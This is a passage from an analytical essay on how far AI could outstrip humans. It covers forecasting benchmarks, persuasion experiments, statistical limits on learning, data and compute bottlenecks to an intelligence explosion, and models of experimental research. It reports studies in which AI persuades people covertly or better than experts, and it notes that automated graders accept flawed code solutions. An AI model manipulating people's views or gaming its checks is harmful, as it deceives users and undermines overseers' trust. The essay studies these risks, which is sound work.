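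ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows a similar result, though its comparison is weaker. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so zero is perfect and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Early in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the best language model 0.017 points behind superforecasters, a gap of about a year's progress, and projected parity for November. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets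 and forecasting platforms.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It argues that teams that discuss and update do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute also warns that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and has promised a new round with superforecasters. Metaculus's contests are the better test because their human forecasts are up to date and come from a team.

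Another complaint is that AI systems may be copying the crowd. On market questions, ForecastBench shows every forecaster a recent market price, which already sums up many people's opinions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market price and found that 442 did significantly worse. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. When ForecastBench's own baseline models could not see the price, they did barely better than answering 50% every time, and even with it they did worse than if they had repeated it. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

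De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, suggests that the bots have improved because they can do a full analysis where people, short of time, often rely on judgement. He is a skilled forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people, but he has since changed his mind and now works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. He reports that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that speed matters in few areas outside games, but if de Neufville is right, it matters in forecasting too.

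AI did much better than people in a test closer to business strategy. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Language models compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and predicted which project would raise more. The ranking from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the money the projects actually raised, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The human evaluators, 346 managers and three investors with MBAs, scored between 0.04 and 0.45. This means the best model put about 79% of pairs in the right order and the best person about 60%.

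These managers were survey participants who had experience evaluating business options but were not trained forecasters, and thirty projects is a small sample. Kickstarter campaigns also finish within weeks, so the result fits Barak and Edelman's curve, on which skill helps most at intermediate time horizons. Still, the result shows that on at least one uncertain commercial question, experienced people predicted much less accurately than the same information allowed.

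As of December 2026, the forecasting prediction still holds, because no live contest has shown AI beating a fresh team of trained forecasters. Most of the contest questions were not geopolitical, and nearly all resolved within months. The reason behind the prediction, that people are already close to the irreducible error, is harder to assess. If it is right, the bots' score should settle around zero, and if it is wrong, the score should become clearly positive as the models improve. The two contests with scores near zero are consistent with both possibilities.

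### How a small edge adds up

An advantage too small to show up in a tournament can still be valuable to someone who makes many decisions. Suppose one forecaster is right on 50% of yes-or-no calls and another on 52%. The difference hardly matters on a single call, but the more calls they each make, the more likely the second forecaster is to have more correct calls in total.

| Independent calls | Chance that the 52% forecaster is right on more than half |
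|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 100 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 89% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% |

If one forecaster is right 52% of the time and another 50%, and each bets 1% of their current money at even odds on 1,000 calls, the better one typically ends up about 42% richer and the other about 5% poorer, because gains increase the size of later bets. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes around 2,400 calls, but the spring Metaculus contest had only 99 shared questions. A tournament finding of "no meaningful advantage" is therefore compatible with an advantage worth a great deal of money.

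A small edge adds up over many calls only if the calls are independent and the forecaster can act on each one without moving the odds. A thousand bets that all rest on one view of interest rates amount to a single bet. To profit in a financial market, a forecaster must be more accurate than the market price, not just other forecasters, and Dominus found no entry that demonstrably was. A chief executive who makes five large acquisitions in a career gets almost nothing from a two-point edge, much as Barak and Edelman would expect, while a retailer that sets thousands of prices a week could gain a lot from it.

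### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about superhuman persuasion, noting that being much cleverer than a dog does not help much in persuading it to give up a bone. However, experiments with people now show that AI can change opinions more effectively than trained persuaders, at least in writing.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a randomised experiment from August 2025 on attitudes to immigration. Some participants chatted with an AI system that argued for immigration, and others watched a human advocate do so in a 30- to 60-second video. The chats moved opinion by 0.203 scale points on average and the videos by 0.135. Part of this difference may come from the format, since only the chatbot could answer a person's particular doubts.

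*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) removed that problem by having both sides converse in text. British participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, and a computer paired them at random with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders were at first 132 ordinary people, followed by more select groups. The most persuasive people had time to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did compared with the AI. The AI was still more persuasive than the experts. A review of the research in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) likewise reports that AI has outdone paid persuaders and political consultants. It adds that in large experiments, AI's persuasive power came mainly from the amount of factual information in its answers, rather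 than from the size of the model or tailoring to the individual. This suggests that AI wins largely by producing relevant facts faster than a person can type them, and that a more intelligent model may not be much more persuasive.

The effects also seem to be much smaller outside a survey. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, by working arguments into conversations over eight weeks. Their views barely changed, although the researchers had picked the topic partly because it comes up naturally in so many conversations. In a conventional experiment run for comparison, 1,406 people each had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their existing view. This moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points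 on a five-point scale, about ten times as much as the hidden persuasion. An effect of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 64th. The one-conversation result also counts against Narayanan's remark on the EFF podcast that no text will persuade readers of something they never wanted to believe.

The prediction about self-interest remains untested, because participants in these experiments lost nothing by changing a survey answer. Narayanan and Kapoor, who made the prediction, had already raised this criticism of an earlier evaluation of AI models, in which the most participants could lose was a £20 bonus that they could give to charity, as many people do willingly. A proper test would need participants with something substantial to lose and skilled human manipulators for comparison, which few ethics committees would approve. The broader claim that human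 persuaders are already near the limit looks wrong for opinions expressed in text, where AI has beaten experts who were paid to win.

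## What the available data can and cannot teach

All 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge worked from the same survey answers, and none could predict much. Better reasoning gets more out of a data set, but only up to a point. More of the same data will help if the data set is too small, but no amount of it will help if the question needs a different kind of data.

### The price of a small difference

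Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 51% of the time, and someone has to say which, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case. After n flips, the share of heads typically differs from the coin's true probability of heads by about 0.5/√n, its standard deviation. The natural cut-off is 50.5%, half a percentage point from each candidate. To keep both error rates at 5%, that half point must equal 1.645 standard deviations. This gives √n = 1.645 × 0.5/0.005 = 164.5, or about 27,000 flips.

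In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no test for choosing between two such hypotheses is better than comparing how probable each makes the data. For a coin, this only requires counting heads, so a superintelligence can do no better than a patient child. Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough reduces the average number of flips to about 13,000, and no other stopping rule with the same error rates needs fewer on average.

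The number of observations needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size. It takes around 270 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from a fair one, but 2.7 million if the coin lands heads 50.1% of the time. For the same reason, medical researchers need enormous trials to detect small benefits.

These figures apply to a reasoner who has only the results of the flips. A camera would change them, just as it raised the ceiling in the game with bent coins. The calculation also gives only the minimum amount of data needed, so a learner that uses far more has plenty of room to improve.

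### Questions that more of the same data cannot answer

Economists say that a question has an identification problem when the uncertainty remains however large the sample grows. Dominitz and Manski use such problems to test the idea of superintelligence. One of their examples is American polling in May 2024, when 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump but fewer than 1.4% of the people sampled responded. Trump supporters who answered therefore made up about 0.7% of the sample. His support could have been anywhere from 0.7%, if no non-respondents supported him, to 99.4%, if all of them did. Sampling a hundred times as many people at the same response rate would leave this range unchanged.

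Pollsters get a single number by assuming that people who don't answer resemble those who do. Dominitz and Manski find this assumption hard to believe and prefer weaker ones that give a range. For example, if support among non-respondents is within five points of support among respondents, Trump's true support is between about 49.5% and 59.3%, which leaves open whether he had a majority. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility".

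Questions about causes have the same problem, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under the treatment they did not get. Suppose half of a large group took a drug, and 80% of them recovered, compared with 60% of those who didn't take it.

- If everyone had taken the drug, between 40% and 90% would have recovered, depending on how it would have affected the half who went without it.
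- If nobody had taken it, between 30% and 80% would have recovered.
- The effect of the drug could therefore be anything from 40 percentage points of harm to 60 points of benefit.

Randomly assigning the drug would narrow the range, but a billion more records of this kind would not. Random assignment ensures that the two groups differ only by chance before treatment. In practice, some patients drop out or ignore their assignment, which brings back part of the problem. Climate scientists cannot run such a trial. They have only one climate history, and several models fit it reasonably well.

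Identification limits what anyone can learn from a given set of data and assumptions. If these leave a range of possible answers, a more intelligent analyst can do no better than report the correct range. The same analyst might narrow that range by finding a source that nobody had used, such as tax records for people who won't tell a survey their income, or by noticing that some accident had assigned a treatment almost at random.

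Dominitz and Manski doubt that current AI will be better than people at finding credible assumptions. They observe that published machine-learning methods usually fill in missing values by assuming they resemble the observed ones, and they found no method that reported a range instead. This is a fair criticism of those methods but weaker evidence about language models, which can draw on the economists' own literature when they analyse a survey. Dominitz and Manski also allow that AI may one day find an approach people cannot yet imagine.

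### Why prediction might resist self-improvement

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) builds a more general argument on limits like these. It responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who modelled the growth rate of a machine's intelligence as the effort spent improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort grows with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also grows with intelligence, growth settles to a steady rate and there is no intelligence explosion.

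To find out which is more likely, Benthall examines prediction, which most other skills depend on. His ideal predictor follows Bayes' rule, P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D), which gives the probability of a hypothesis H given data D. Such a predictor can improve in four ways.

- It can calculate more accurately, until the calculation is exact.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
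- It can start from a better prior, P(H), its belief before seeing any data. But without data it has no intelligent way to choose one.
- It can get better data. Benthall sees no upper bound here, but the system has to interact with the world to collect them.

A system that only rewrites its own code would soon need better hardware and data. Benthall concludes that people worried about superintelligence would do better to focus on policy for data access and storage, though he concedes that his argument is not decisive.

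The argument shows that limits exist, but not that they are close. For most real problems, an exact Bayesian calculation would involve more hypotheses than any computer can handle, so every practical predictor approximates, and better approximations could help a great deal. The point about priors also depends on a strict definition. AI researchers often test designs on data they already have to find ones that learn faster. Benthall would count this as learning from data, but it requires no new observations, and an AI system could do it entirely within a data centre.

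### The loss that training never removes

Developers can measure a language model's progress at prediction. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. For a model with N adjustable numbers trained on D tokens, the loss closely follows the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. As the model and the data set grow, the last two terms shrink and the loss approaches E, the irreducible loss.

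DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla model estimated β at about 0.28, which means that halving the data term takes about twelve times as much text. It estimated E at about 1.69, the same loss as guessing among 5.4 equally likely tokens. Part of E is randomness like that of a fair coin, which nobody can predict with an average loss below ln 2, or about 0.69. A writer might continue a sentence in several ways, so nobody can always predict the next word.

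E is therefore evidence of a floor on the loss in predicting text, but it is extrapolated from a fitted curve. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the Chinchilla data and got 1.82 for E. The value is also specific to one collection of text and one family of models, and may include errors that a different design would avoid.

We can infer little about the limit of intelligence from the lowest possible loss, because a large gain in capability can barely change the average loss. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to almost 100%. Its loss on that token falls by 4.6, but its average loss falls by only 0.0046. A model that reached the lowest possible loss would also be far more capable than the people whose writing it predicts. If a web page prints a huge number followed by its two prime factors, the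 author only had to multiply the primes, but a model has to factor the number to predict them.

### Training data beyond the human level

Developers may run out of useful data long before a model reaches any such floor. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, examines whether a data shortage would stop AI systems from taking over AI research and building better successors at an accelerating pace. It distinguishes three kinds of shortage.

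| Shortage | What is missing | Expected effect once AI does the research |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More examples like those a developer already has | Small, because better software means getting the same ability from less data |
| Quality | Examples that show the same skills at a higher level | Slower progress once AI passes the best human examples |
| Coverage | Examples of skills absent from the data | Slower progress early on, when AI invents techniques that no human has written about |

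High-quality data becomes scarce at what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling. Developers now improve their data by filtering out poor text, turning existing software into exercises and paying experts. Forethought cites press reports that OpenAI hired more than 100 former investment bankers at about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. These methods all draw on skill that people already have. Beyond the ceiling, an AI system has to produce better examples than any it has seen, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training its successor to reach the same answer quickly. This is possible, but it uses a lot of computing power.

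The shortage of coverage comes from what Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Today's models learned about the transformer, the network design behind most of them, from millions of posts, tutorials and programs. A technique an AI system invents next year will have no such literature. A human researcher could learn it from a paper or two, but language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. An AI system doing research might therefore match people on existing techniques but fall behind them on those it invents. It could write its own tutorials and exercises, but this takes effort, and models often learn less from such material than from human writing.

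Forethought argues that both data problems slow every step by about the same factor. Suppose that without them, progress from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI would take four months, and progress from there to superintelligence would take one month. If data problems make each step take 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes 1.5 months, so progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

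The conclusion depends on data problems slowing both steps by the same factor, and on how steep the acceleration was to begin with. In the example, data problems would have to make the second step six times longer, instead of 1.5 times, for it to take as long as the first. If the two steps would otherwise have taken four months and three, doubling the second would be enough. The slowdown may well grow, because examples could become harder to make and check as the skills they teach become more advanced. Forethought also considers a model in which the difficulty builds up gradually before the human level and then stops growing, which would make later progress faster than past trends suggest.

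### Learning from answers that a computer can check

To get past the human level, a system needs a way to judge its attempts other than comparing them with human examples. AlphaZero played chess against itself, and the rules determined who won. In mathematics and programming, developers can have a model attempt many problems, then train it on the solutions that pass a proof checker or a set of tests.

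Such training can teach a model a great deal without any new facts about the world. The rules of chess, for example, already determine the best move in every position, and practice only works out what follows from them. But such training cannot supply facts that don't follow from known rules. Simulating a billion coin flips cannot reveal whether a real coin is biased, because the simulated coin has whatever bias the programmer gave it.

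The checker also has to be reliable, especially on hard problems. Suppose it accepts every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones. If 10% of the model's attempts are correct, 69% of the solutions the checker accepts will be correct. On harder problems, where only 1% of attempts are correct, that figure falls to 17%, and the model would be training mostly on mistakes. Proof checkers almost never accept wrong solutions, but tests of ordinary software do. On SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept (Reed, 2026, *The Goodhart Singularity*).

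Good checks are also slow to build. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for leading AI developers, says a shortage of human experts slows the work. To build an environment that teaches models to resist malicious instructions, he needs top specialists in attacking models, and there are few to hire. He warns that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

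### Would a better learning algorithm be enough?

For the rest of the economy, Forethought predicts that AI researchers will invent a learning method that needs no more data than a person does. The human brain shows that such learning is possible. Forethought adds that learning methods carry over to new fields much better than trained skills do. A network trained only on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's method produced networks that mastered both, and the transformer works for images and sound as well as text. Developers could refine a method on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones. If 1,000 people in each occupation then recorded their work for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of experience in every job.

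There is little sign yet that AI can invent such a method. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI systems could find a training technique as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gain, after experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, but Forethought's forecast depends on this kind of research.

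METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for a wider effect in the records for seven algorithmic efficiency problems and found no clear acceleration by August. But in October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that broke one of those records, lowering the exponent of matrix multiplication from about 2.37 to 2.25. That is a major discovery about algorithms, though not about learning from less data. Forethought is itself unsure how much the data efficiency of training has improved so far.

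Learning during a task, without retraining, looks more promising. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models improved substantially over only ten plays of a board game, which no earlier model had done. Forethought lists this kind of learning as one of four routes to human-level efficiency.

Reed's main objection is that for most valuable tasks the relevant data do not exist, so even a perfect learning algorithm would have nothing to learn from. There is plenty of writing about how to negotiate or raise money for a company, but hardly any step-by-step record of people doing it. Reed compares training on such writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He also doubts that AI researchers confined to a data centre could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on.

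Forethought's recordings would partly address this objection because they would show the steps. But a recording of a saleswoman shows only the offer she made, not how the customer would have responded to a different one, which is the identification problem again. A system trained on recordings could become as good as the people in them, and comparing thousands of workers would show which habits correlate with success. But someone usually has to try a new approach to find out whether it works better.

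Companies may also refuse to share their data, because exclusive knowledge often protects them from competitors. Forethought expects most to agree eventually, for a high price or on condition that the resulting AI works only for them. It admits that negotiations could fail, since the last company to hold out can demand the most. Even so, it guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion in AI research.

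### Data that only action can provide

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that a system cannot gain a much broader understanding of the world by working on itself. He says language models learned quickly because billions of people, over thousands of years, had already observed and tested things and condensed the results into concepts and laws that a model could absorb from text. Now that models have taken in most of this record, he expects further training on it to bring diminishing returns.

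Heylighen accepts that AI can find patterns that people have missed, such as the molecular causes of different cancers, if it has good data about something with a regular structure. New data of this quality come from acting in the world with instruments, guided by hypotheses about what to look for. He thinks people do this best by working together, supported by AI, robots and sensors, and that no AI system can do it alone.

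The coin and drug examples are good evidence that action is needed, since only new flips or a new trial can settle those questions. They do not show that people must be the ones to act. An AI system that could order laboratory tests or run a business would also collect data, at whatever pace the experiments allowed. Heylighen's argument is therefore about the limits of what a system can learn in isolation, and it applies less as developers connect their systems to the world.

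Reed draws a hopeful conclusion from the same need. If AI can become superhuman in most fields only by being widely used in them, outsiders will see it coming, and the organisations that hold valuable data will have some power over how fast it arrives. He also suggests that policymakers worry too much about what AI companies do with their systems internally. This argument is less reassuring for programming, mathematics and computer security, where a system can practise inside a data centre on problems with checkable answers and could far surpass people before anyone outside the company had used it.

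## Experiments and other inputs that thinking cannot replace

New data often come from experiments, and much of the time an experiment takes is not spent thinking. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considers how much this would hold back a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and can direct a laboratory through a computer. He doubts both that such a system would transform the world within days and that it would add very little. He suggests asking, for each task, how much being smarter helps and over what period.

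### Five limits and the ways around them

Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve or speed up.

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machines run at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
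- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments slow down many changes that would work technically.
- **The laws of physics.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

He expects these limits to be severe at first and then, except for the laws of physics, to ease as intelligence "increasingly routes around" them. For example, an AI system might develop a test on cells in a dish that replaces a slower one on live animals, or help build a bigger particle accelerator.

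Biology is Amodei's main example. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as a microscope or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks a much larger supply of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them and many of the discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei therefore predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because experiments take time and scientists have to repeat and revise them.

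The CRISPR story is good evidence that ideas were the scarce input in that case, but a few such stories cannot show how often ideas are the scarce input. A reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because it treats human imperfections and existing institutions and laws as tighter constraints than he does.

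### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a fraction f of a project's time is fixed, and AI does the rest s times as fast. The project then takes f + (1 − f)/s of its original time, so it speeds up by a factor of 1/(f + (1 − f)/s), a formula computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If f is 20%, doing the rest ten times as fast makes the whole project 3.6 times as fast, and doing it a hundred times as fast makes it 4.8 times as fast. Even if the rest took no time, the speed-up would be only fivefold, and a ten-year project would still take two years.

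By the same arithmetic, a project can become ten times as fast only if the fixed part takes at most a tenth of the original time. However, the formula describes how long one project takes, and a field can run many projects at once. Even if every new drug needs at least a year of trials, a thousand teams can test a thousand drugs at the same time. Fixed delays slow a field most when each experiment depends on the one before. Amodei's forecast therefore relies heavily on his belief that many, perhaps most, major discoveries in biology are independent of one another. He bases this belief on his experience as a biologist and gives no count.

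### Adding AI researchers without adding computers

The most important bottleneck may be in AI research, because AI systems that speed up this research could help build better successors, which might speed it up further. Researchers run experiments to learn which ideas work, and experiments need computing power. Some people therefore expect progress to stay slow no matter how many AI researchers a company adds, unless it also adds computers.

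Economists describe such cases with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. If the two inputs start out equally important, the function is Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where Y is the pace of progress, K is computing power and L is research labour, including the work of AI systems. All three equal 1 today. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. When ρ is below zero, increasing one input while the other stays fixed raises Y only up to a limit.

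If ρ is negative and K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so Y approaches (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2 this is 2⁵, or 32. The figure of about 30 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay that sets out this objection in detail before arguing against it, comes from this calculation. It would mean that with today's computing power, AI research could never go more than about 30 times as fast, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers.

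The pace of progress, as a multiple of today's, depends on ρ as follows.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 1,000 | None |

The four rows are hard to tell apart with ten times the labour, but with a million times the labour, the fastest is 500 times as fast as the slowest. We may therefore learn little from observing today's AI companies about how far research could eventually speed up.

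### The case for strong bottlenecks

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies a similar function to research in general. His model depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the tasks depend on one another. He measures that dependence with a number that plays the same role as ρ, and he thinks it is around −1 in a typical field. At that value, the tasks combine as a harmonic average, in which the worst results count most. In an April talk, which the San Francisco Fed published as *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), he said that "Bottlenecks kill infinities" and noted that the harmonic average of one and infinity is only two.

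About a third of research spending goes to things other than labour, such as machines, materials and buildings. In Jones's model, making all of these infinitely productive would speed up progress by a factor of 2.25. This is the product of two factors of 1.5, one from removing the delays they cause and the other from spending the money on labour instead. If AI could do only half of these non-labour tasks, progress would speed up by a factor of 1.44.

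Progress speeds up far more when AI also takes over the work of human researchers. If machines were infinitely good at everything they did, the amount of work left to humans would limit the speed of progress.

| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 80% | 56 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

The figures are upper bounds, because they assume that telescopes and laboratory equipment become infinitely productive too. According to Jones, a superintelligence could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but might do so only modestly in drug development or particle physics.

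His value of −1 comes from an earlier study he did with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That study compared teams made up of different people, so it is indirect evidence about machines. Jones also notes that over fifty years, the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10¹⁷, while the productivity of the whole economy has roughly tripled. This is strong evidence that a huge improvement in one kind of task need not transform everything else. It is weaker evidence about AI that can do most kinds of task, for which Jones's own model allows very large gains.

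In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) agrees that growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links. But he adds that weak links may make AI more dangerous even while they delay its benefits, since damage to a single link can break the chain. A system that could not speed up medicine much might still do great harm by breaking into a virology laboratory's computers.

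### The case for weaker ones

The essay on compute bottlenecks reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap AI research at between 2 and 100 times its current pace. It argues that the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0.

- Most estimates measure what happens over a short period. Given longer, firms reorganise to make better use of whichever input is plentiful, and fast-thinking AI systems might do this within days or weeks.
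- Economists have usually observed changes of only about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital. AI could change it by a factor of thousands or millions.
- The estimates cover more workers, but not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best.
- Better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same computers, so the number of experiments can grow even when computing power doesn't.
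- There are several ways to improve AI, including small experiments and better software around an existing model. Computing power would have to block all of them.

Sceptics can answer the point about more experiments by saying that only experiments close in size to the biggest training runs reveal what works at the frontier. The essay replies that training runs have grown faster than the supply of computers over the past ten years, so the number of such experiments has fallen, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is a good reply if the earlier experiments were as informative as the later ones. The essay also calls any ceiling below ten implausibly low, but that claim rests mainly on what AI researchers think they could do with unlimited help, so it adds little independent evidence.

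One reader of the essay argued against a strongly negative ρ on different grounds. Over 13 years, the computing power available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while human research labour grew by only three or four. If neither input could replace the other, a shortage of labour should by now be limiting almost all progress, and extra computing power should be nearly worthless. But AI companies want more of both. Another reader replied that computing also became far cheaper, so companies would have bought relatively more of it anyway. Estimating ρ therefore requires comparing the change in the mix of inputs with the change in their prices.

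The essay gives a 10 to 40% chance that better software alone will raise the effective computing power for training by a factor of 100,000 or more in under a year. A range that wide is reasonable because both sides borrow their values of ρ from other settings, and the ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. The ceiling is 4 at ρ = −0.5 and 1,024 at ρ = −0.1.

### Luuk's model of trial and error

The production function leaves out what researchers do with an experiment. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models research as a search through hypotheses, most of which lead nowhere. An agent of intelligence β picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance that its next choice is productive is β + (1 − β)r. Each test takes the same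 time, whoever chose the hypothesis.

The intelligence multiplier M is how many times as fast the more intelligent of two agents finds its next productive hypothesis:

M = [β_high + (1 − β_high)r] / [β_low + (1 − β_low)r]

Luuk gives an ordinary agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9. If half of all hypotheses are productive, M is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7. If one in twenty is productive, M is 0.905/0.145, or about 6.2. As productive hypotheses become rarer, M rises towards a cap of 9, the ratio of the two intelligence levels (0.9/0.1).

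Luuk then simulated agents working through 100 possible discoveries, some of which they could test only after making others. Most scenarios contained useless hypotheses. A test took one unit of time in the digital domain and 100 in the physical. In two scenarios, ten key discoveries required authorisation, which made each take 20 times as long in the digital domain and five times as long in the physical. The table gives the average time over 100 runs for an agent to make all the discoveries it could.

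| Scenario | Ordinary (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent (β = 0.9) | Perfect (β = 1) | Multiplier, ordinary to superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no useless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| The same, with three useless hypotheses per real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
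| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Intelligence helps most when there are many bad ideas to avoid. But even a perfect agent, which never wastes a test if a productive one is available, needs 902 units of time in the physical domain, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk argues that a sudden leap in physical technology would require both a large multiplier and a short total time, but when tests are slow, the multiplier can be large while the total time remains long.

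Waiting for authorisation makes the superintelligent agent take almost five times as long in the digital domain, but the ordinary agent only 1.6 times as long. The superintelligent agent wastes little time on bad ideas, so waiting makes up most of its total time, though it still finishes well before the ordinary agent. Luuk concludes that governments should limit what AI systems can do and know before limiting their intelligence.

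### Could a smarter agent design better tests?

The cap of nine follows from the values Luuk chose for β. Because β cannot exceed 1, no agent can be more than ten times as fast as one with a β of 0.1. When Luuk sets the weaker agent's β at 0.009, the cap rises to 100 and the simulated multiplier in the physical domain is 55. Luuk does not measure the β of human scientists, so the model cannot show how much faster than people a superintelligence would be.

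The assumption that intelligence never shortens a test is a more serious problem. Suppose the superintelligent agent in the physical domain first spent 300 units of time developing a test that took a tenth as long. The remaining work would take about 98 units instead of 979, for a total of 398. The agent would then be 22 times as fast as the ordinary one, far above the supposed cap.

Luuk calls this the model's strongest structural assumption. The defence is that a new test is itself a hypothesis that must be checked by slow experiments. But scientists check a method once and then use it thousands of times. Luuk accepts that later tests could become much faster and that the simulation leaves this out. Amodei expects this speedup in biology, where he thinks new tools for measurement and intervention drive most progress.

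The agents also test one hypothesis at a time. A company with a thousand laboratories could test a thousand at once, which would help an unintelligent agent most, because it could find the productive ideas by brute force. Total time would fall, and intelligence would be less of an advantage. But laboratories cost money, and a company cannot run tests in parallel when each depends on the result of the last.

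Better thinking could hardly have removed some past delays in research. Luuk's example is the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. A superintelligence in 1964 might have designed a suitable accelerator much sooner, but someone would still have had to build it. The model is therefore more convincing as an argument that physical research takes a minimum amount of time than as an estimate of that time.

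### Why the length of each cycle matters

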